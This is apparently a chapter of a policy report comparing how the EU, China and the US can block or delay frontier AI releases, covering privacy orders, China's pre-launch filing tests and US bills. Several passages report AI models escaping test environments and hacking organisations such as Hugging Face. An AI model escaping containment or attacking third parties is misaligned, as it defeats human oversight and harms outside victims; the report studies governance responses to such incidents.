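Several groups can prompt the Commission to act but cannot stop a model themselves. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about its developer, and whistleblowers have their own reporting channel. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office an alert by simple majority. A third of its members can propose a demand for documents, but the AI Office may refuse, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

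### Italy's order against ChatGPT

National data protection authorities have a more direct power. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets them ban a company from processing personal data. A chatbot provider has to process whatever its users type, so such an order can shut down the whole service.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models and had not told people about the collection. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Ten days before the order, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

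OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day. In April the Garante said it would lift the order if OpenAI published a clear privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, offered a way to correct or erase false information, and asked users to confirm their age. OpenAI had until the end of September to introduce a stronger age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. The Garante did not finish its investigation until December 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million. The company said it would appeal.

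The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured one effect of the shutdown by comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. People in Italy also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, which probably explains part of the recovery.

It was quick because one authority could act alone. When a company has its European headquarters in an EU country, that country's authority normally takes the lead. For most large US technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. OpenAI had no European headquarters in the EU in 2023, so every national authority could act against it. In February 2024 it moved responsibility for its European users' data to an Irish subsidiary, which greatly reduced the number of authorities likely to stop it.

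### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. The Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected, where the company stored the data and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

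DeepSeek had published R1's weights ten days before the order, so anyone in Italy could still download the model and run it privately. This did not seriously undermine the Garante's purpose, because a private copy need not send anything to China. The same order would have achieved almost nothing for an authority worried about what people could do with the model.

### Launches that came late or not at all

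Regulators have also delayed launches without issuing an order. Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023, but the Irish authority had not received a detailed briefing or an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch, gave users more information and more control over their data, and opened Bard to Europeans on 13 July, nearly four months after Americans and Britons got access.

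Meta waited longer. In June 2024 the Irish authority asked it to stop preparing to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed and postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, arguing that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. It launched the assistant in Europe in March 2025, with fewer features and a model it had not trained on those posts. Meta could therefore launch without the European data, and part of the nine-month wait was its own choice.

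In other cases, companies held products back before any regulator objected. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming image-reading models from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", and its licence for Llama 3.2 barred European companies from using the versions that could read images. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after Americans got them, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open up to rivals.

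These statements are weak evidence of what the rules prevented, because a company that wants looser rules benefits from blaming the existing ones for a delay. But they show that some of the burden veto points impose never appears in any regulator's records.

### Whether privacy regulators catch dangerous models

None of these authorities tested whether a model could break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen. The Garante wanted privacy notices and age checks, and Ireland's authority wanted to know about personal data. After OpenAI met the Garante's conditions, ChatGPT returned with the same abilities as before.

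A regulator whose objections are unrelated to severe danger stops dangerous and safe models at the same rate. Suppose a privacy authority blocks 10% of all launches. Of the 10,000 submissions in the earlier example, 1% of which were dangerous, it would stop ten dangerous models and 990 safe ones. The share of dangerous models among those released would still be 1%.

The Italian orders made sense as privacy enforcement, since the authority was protecting people's data and obtained real changes. But they are not evidence that Europe's many veto points protect the public from the most severe risks. The AI Office is the first European authority with both the duty to look for those risks and the power to stop a model because of them.

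### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first hard case began days before the office could use its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both developers, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

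Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said on 14 October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The scientific panel had already held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

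On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. As of 6 December it had not opened any. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission needs formal proceedings to impose a fine, but it can test a model or request a recall without them.

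It is unclear whether the Act applies to the incidents, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised when it broke the story. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a laboratory test, even one that goes badly wrong.

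The Act's wording also gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. Article 52 requires notice as soon as a developer knows that a model will meet the condition, which can be months before launch. The Commission's own guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), excludes models with systemic risk from an exception that other models get for purely internal use.

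Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions either, but that phrase describes planned trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be much easier to defend for a model that the company already sold or later released than for one it never did, because selling or releasing the model would have required the developer to assess the risks from its development.

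If the Act covers such tests, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office may apply to a future escape. If it doesn't, the developer may have no duty under the Act to tell the Commission about the escape.

### Staff and access

The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Pisonero Hernández reports in Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, a group that probably overlaps with the team of 36. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 were additional to the 40 safety staff, the total of 78 would fall short of the 100 that the independent experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter called for in 2025.

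Those experts assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. A team of 36 would then have between two and seven people for each developer. But the experts also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. Otherwise the team would spend much of its time on models no longer near the frontier.

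Staff are of little use if they cannot examine the model. Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May OpenAI was offering access to a new model with strong hacking abilities, while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. A regulator that relies on goodwill sees the models of cooperative companies first, and these are not necessarily the most dangerous.

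The AI Office can now demand access, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web notes that nobody has explained what would happen if the tests revealed a serious problem. The Commission can legally act on such a result, but it has not announced what level of hacking ability would lead it to restrict a model.

### What the design costs and where it comes too late

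So far the AI Act has done little to delay safe models. The well-documented delays came from privacy law or from companies' own decisions, and as far as is publicly known, the Commission has not restricted any frontier model under the Act. Developers have to pay for tests and reports, but they can do much of this work while they finish the model. A harmless model can still go on sale if the AI Office falls behind, because the Act does not require prior approval.

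Because the EU does not require prior approval, a dangerous model can go on sale like any other. If the Commission notices the danger quickly, it can get a hosted model taken offline in Europe, but it cannot recall open weights.

The Commission could reduce this weakness without a new law. It learns of a large model within two weeks of the developer meeting the condition, and signatories of the Code send a risk report before launch. If that report indicated both a serious danger and a breach of the Act, the Commission could use its interim power to stop publication of the weights. But the AI Office would have to read the report in the days before launch, and developers that haven't signed the Code may not send one.

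The Commission's authority also ends at the EU's borders. If it forced a developer to withdraw a hosted model from Europe, criminals elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital, while the hospital's security staff would lose access to it.

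## China: registration before a public launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content, must accept a chatbot before a company can open it to the Chinese public. This is the main system in force that requires official acceptance before a public AI launch. The European Union, by contrast, lets a company launch first and checks later. By the end of October 2026, the CAC had accepted 1,245 generative AI services.

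### Who must file

The duty to register comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text available from AGORA), which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not companies that only do research or use a model internally.

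Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning it could influence what many people think or do. These terms are vague enough to cover almost any popular chatbot.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) recounts how officials developed two separate filings from this article. The algorithm filing is older and less demanding, and dates from 2022 rules on software that recommends videos and news. A company may submit it up to ten working days after launch, and the CAC then has 30 working days to accept a complete file. For the generative AI filing, the company must test its model, submit the results and pass an assessment before launch. The Measures set no deadline for this assessment.

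| Procedure | Who needs it | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of algorithms that recommend or generate content and could sway the public | The national CAC |
| Generative AI filing | Providers of generative AI services that could sway the public | The provincial office, then the national CAC |
| Local registration | Providers of apps that call a model someone has already filed | The local office |

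A new chatbot usually needs both filings, which the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. With local registration, the many small companies that build on someone else's model don't have to repeat the full assessment. Local registration resembles what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit.

### What the tests measure

A national standards committee on cybersecurity, TC260, turned the assessment into numbers. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government or split the country. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights (including privacy), and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main tests are:

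- **Training data.** The company samples each source and rejects it if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. People then read at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
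- **Refusals.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture. Without these, a developer could pass by making the model refuse every question that mentions politics. Developers still seem to rely heavily on refusal. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested a range of models on 2,303 questions and found that the most compliant ones did well by refusing ambiguous or borderline questions.

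These pass marks suit a regulator that wants to reduce the amount of forbidden speech. If a company tests 300 questions that its model should refuse, the model can answer 15 and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or rumours, but a single complete answer about making a pathogen could be enough for an attacker. The tests also examine a model's written replies to questions, so they would not measure whether it can break into a network by working alone for several hours. Under the 2024 document, providers should pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that deceives people or copies itself, but the document includes no test for any of these.

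A national standard with the same name took over as the practical benchmark in 2025.

### How many services have passed, and how long they waited

The number of accepted services has grown every year. Cui (2025), a China Daily report, gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figure for 2025. The latest count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

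| Date | Services with a generative AI filing | Added since the previous date | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 238 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 446 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 497 | 50 |

Local offices had registered another 955 apps by the end of October. Most entries on these lists are not frontier models, since the rules apply to small customer-service bots as well as to DeepSeek's best model.

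The CAC publishes the services it accepts, but not how many companies applied, how many it refused or how long they waited. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an approval rate or tell from the totals how long review takes. For example, 50 acceptances a month could mean an average wait of two months with about 100 applications in progress, or six months with about 300.

Individual cases suggest that the wait can be long. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that CAC officials had come to its office to test its model. The model failed the first time for reasons the company found unclear, so its staff asked other companies what to change. It passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months. This is one anonymous account and may not be typical, but it shows that refusals happen and that a company can read the published standard and still have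 to guess what officials want.

Apple waited much longer. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reports that Apple's AI features won approval in July 2026, with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba as partners. The features had been available in the United States since October 2024. Apple also had to choose partners and adapt its product during those 21 months, so the review accounts for an unknown part of the delay.

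Foreign developers generally face a higher barrier. Under the 2024 requirements, companies that build on another firm's model must use one that the authorities have already accepted. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* describes the difficulty of offering foreign models to the Chinese public as an advantage for local firms. Local governments also have an interest in approvals. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the city government advertised that the city's companies held 30% of the country's filings. A provincial office that reviews applications may therefore be part of a government that wants as many as possible to succeed.

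### Open weights and customers abroad

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in China, so a company can publish a model's weights or sell access abroad without passing the CAC's assessment. Chinese developers have done both on a large scale. Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, with open weights in July 2026. In August the model escaped from a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Testing the chatbot's answers to political questions would not have revealed this risk.

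The government can stop such releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers from the government's inaction that officials did not consider the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He notes that open models have brought Chinese companies attention, users and investment, and that President Xi Jinping endorsed openness in a July speech that also called for control.

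In October the commerce and science ministries took a first step towards a separate control by proposing to add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Citing an account linked to the state broadcaster, Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the thresholds for large models are more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

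Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, while the ministries consider comments on the draft. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the announcement from China's Ministry of Commerce, says this covers selling a technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, and a foreign takeover of its owner. The ministry can also demand registration in other cases by sending a notice, much as the US Commerce Department did with its letter to Anthropic. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, and the state-linked account said they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording suggests a grant of permission, although the announcement describes only a duty to register.

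The final rules would leave most routes abroad open. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua how the commerce ministry would treat each one:

- A company that publishes weights would get an automatic licence, almost as soon as it applied.
- A company that serves foreigners through an API, an app or a website would need no export licence.
- A company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would need a licence, though the process would be easier if it used its own cloud abroad.

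Like the abandoned US rule on model weights, this does more to keep technology from foreign rivals than to prevent misuse. A foreign criminal could still use the model through an API or download it. But the draft would cover two dangerous abilities, banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code and restricting technology that helps find software flaws.

### Rules for severe dangers

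Chinese officials have written about catastrophic risk for several years, mostly in non-binding documents. In 2024, under the CAC's guidance, TC260 published a safety framework warning that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. It includes a scheme for grading risks and a separate framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

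In May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines asking developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) mentions a mandatory standard for agents that was still unfinished. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China's binding rules control AI output more completely than any other country's but do not cover agents. That conclusion would change if the mandatory standard took effect.

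Most of the binding changes of 2025 and 2026 do not concern registration before launch. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, and rules on AI companions that imitate people took effect in July 2026. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen its monitoring of AI risks but adds no test before release. In November officials promised safety standards covering development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports that gives no text or date. A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plans since 2023.

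### A licence in all but name

The CAC calls its procedure a filing, possibly because Chinese law does not let ministries create new licences through their own rules. But a chatbot that needs the filing cannot launch until the CAC accepts it, so the CAC can block a launch by not responding, as US regulators can with a new drug. Biber and Ruhl's advice to ignore a permit's label applies well here.

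Officials have wide discretion at each step. They decide which services could sway the public, they can test a model with their own questions, and they don't have to publish refusals. They also face no deadline that a company could cite when a review takes too long. The published pass marks limit this discretion somewhat, because developers know which tests to prepare for.

Officials continue to supervise products after accepting them, and many products seem to have launched without registering. *人工智能月刊* (2026), published by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times as many as the 2,200 services and apps on the two official lists in October. Some had probably broken content rules rather than filing rules, so the figure does not measure evasion, but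 it shows how much work remains for officials after launch.

### Fast approval or a filter for speech

Some Western compliance specialists see the system as evidence that prior approval can work at scale. IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026) describes the assessment as a routine part of releasing a product. Compliance Week's *Compliance is not your AI bottleneck* explains that Chinese companies collect the required evidence while they build a model, rather than all at the end. This supports one part of the case for licensing, that an authority can handle hundreds of applications a year if it tells companies what to submit and lets small apps rely on a model it has already reviewed.

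Chinese progress at the frontier is weaker evidence about whether the filing causes delay. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models compete with American ones, so the filing has not stopped Chinese developers from building strong models. But training, internal use and the publication of weights fall outside the CAC's assessment, so a developer can keep improving its models before its chatbot is registered. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on ordinary Chinese users, who may get products months late. The shortage of advanced chips would also make it hard to isolate any delay caused by the rules.

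The opposing view is that the CAC is fast at a task that has little to do with severe danger. Webster considers China's rules for domestic AI services unusually well developed, above all for political censorship and monitoring, and the published tests support that. A reviewer who checks only for forbidden speech is no more likely than Italy's privacy regulator to catch a dangerous model. The absence of a known catastrophe doesn't prove that the filing works, because there may have been no sufficiently dangerous model to catch. British and American government testers rated recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking.

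That could change soon. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted in June that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. Hogue-Spears argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the government would need to add little to its existing rules to control such a model. This is true of its legal power over a public chatbot, since "security assessment" is broad enough to include a hacking test. But the government would still need people who can run the test, a standard for failing it, and a way to apply it before a company publishes the weights. The draft export ban on technology for generating malicious code might provide a way to test models before their weights are published, but only if officials decide that the ban covers general-purpose models that are good at hacking.

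## US legislation: disclosure laws in force and bills that would add a licence or a power to block

The US has no equivalent of the filing China requires before a company opens a chatbot to the public. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The main state laws require developers to disclose how they handle severe risks, but give no official the power to block a model's release. Members of Congress have proposed stronger controls since 2023. By early December 2026, they had made three serious proposals that would let the federal government block a release, one of which would require a licence.

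### What California and New York make developers disclose

California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, later introduced SB 53, which his office presented as a disclosure law for the largest AI companies in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

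SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophe, under the law, is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone build a weapon or escaped its developer's control. Large developers must:

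- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessment;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report serious safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

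The law also protects whistleblowers and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, as TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) notes. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework. If a company promised not to release any model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, and then released one, the Attorney General could seek a fine. But the company wrote the promise and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

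New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law but ended up close to it. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to replace most of it, and the final amendments dropped the ban. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. They must also file a statement about their ownership with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The office can collect information and write rules, but developers don't need its approval to launch a model.

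Both states therefore let companies release models without prior approval. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, centred on published safety frameworks. Illinois's legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. An audit gives outsiders better evidence than a company's own report, but the company still decides whether to launch.

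### From a licensing plan to a kill switch

In Congress, licensing was proposed first. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, on condition that they tested models before deployment, managed risks and reported incidents. Blumenthal's office gave GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would need a licence. GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier, so a licensing threshold set at its level of capability would cover many ordinary models.

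In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers would have to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for tests of whether people could turn them into weapons or lose control of them. A developer that refused to take part could not lawfully deploy its model. But the bill set no passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could still deploy a model with alarming results. The bill left the department to propose a permanent system later.

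The debate at the time was more about stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined safety rules with a three-year preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

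The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and be audited twice a year. Its 269 pages also covered other matters, including content moderation and disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry groups, civil society and trade unions all opposed parts of it.

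On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises Congress for going from draft to bill in seven weeks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend a model, which would make it a stronger check on releases than any state law.

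Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bipartisan bill the same day, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

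This after-the-fact power works only for hosted models. No developer could meet the duty for open-weight models, so Congress would have to exempt those models or, in effect, ban the ones above a certain level of capability.

Senators from both parties were also negotiating a bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the September draft included a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others), and would have overridden state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected a bill within days. A month later, the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar still seemed far from a deal on a bill they were discussing, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

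Anthropic also wrote a draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The criticism is awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had asked in June for a federal power to block models.

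### The three proposals of late 2026

The three main proposals now before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. They differ in who tests the models and in what happens if the government does not act.

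| Feature | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Models covered | Advanced models | Frontier models, which the July bill defined as those trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
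| Who decides on release | The regulator | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks the model |
| Standard of danger | The conditions for approval | No binding federal safety standards; in July, imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order | Federal safety standards; serious and immediate danger for an emergency order |
| What silence means | Release stays blocked | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead once the required tests are done |
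| Timing | Approval before release | In July, emergency orders lasting about 45 days, or up to 90 if final | Emergency orders almost at once, most other rules after 18 months |

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a true permission regime. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, but it would also reverse the default, because a release can currently go ahead if officials say nothing.

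Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for the regulator's decision and no special appeal. Ordinary administrative law would fill part of the gap, because unless Congress provides otherwise, a company can challenge an agency's refusal in court, and a judge can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed. Exporters lack this protection because Congress exempted export licensing. A developer could sue, but the lawsuit could easily take longer than the months for which its model stays competitive, so a short deadline in the Act would help it far more.

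In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) favoured placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. He wanted a law because voluntary monitoring would reach only the companies that agreed to it.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sorted developers into several tiers. Any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations was a "frontier developer", and heavier duties depended on how much it and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months (Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). Spending is a better test than the revenue threshold in SB 53 and the June draft, because a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. The co-sponsors argued that the spending test would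 also spare small companies (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

Under the bill's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model's development, deployment or use inside the company if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, a provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, and a final order would generally last up to 90 days but could be renewed.

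In June, Anthropic had to satisfy several agencies before Fable could return. Under the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, a suspended model would instead come back unless the Secretary acted again. That would protect developers from orders that officials have forgotten or no longer support, but a dangerous model could also return because an overworked department missed a deadline.

Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would still face outside checks and the threat of an order. But without a federal standard, a verifier must judge a model largely against the developer's own framework, so a company that promised less would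 be easier to clear.

A coalition of more than a dozen groups had objected to this in September. Its letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for mandatory safety standards set by the government, not the companies, and for compulsory independent audits. ARI had earlier judged the July bill better than the June draft but still in need of critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

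#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

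No official has to approve a release under this arrangement. But if the law forbids a launch until evaluators have finished testing, a shortage of evaluators would hold up safe models just as a slow licensing office would. Congress could prevent such delays by letting a launch go ahead when the evaluators miss a fixed date, but then the shortage would let untested models through.

The draft would also let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into new models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, which would go further than any of the earlier bills.

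Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help victims like Hugging Face, even without a contract with the developer. Liability also covers cases that evaluators miss, but it deters a developer less when the damage could exceed the developer's assets, as Shavell's theory predicts.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the emergency authority as "targeted" and promises due process, but does not explain how a developer could appeal. A company would still have more to rely on than it did with the June letter, because Congress would have defined the danger that justifies an order.

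Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest of the three and consider its biggest problem the 18-month wait before most of its rules take effect. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those rules would start in September 2028. Until then the government could stop a model in an emergency, but it might have no evaluators inside the company to notice the emergency. An agency needs time to hire people and write standards, but Congress could shorten the gap by giving evaluators access first and adding the binding standards later.

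### Private verifiers and CAISI's capacity

MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave most of the testing to independent verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, which promotes this approach, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI but a competitive market of accountable verifiers can. Private firms can also pay specialists more than the government does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals from states, Congress, the executive branch and industry.

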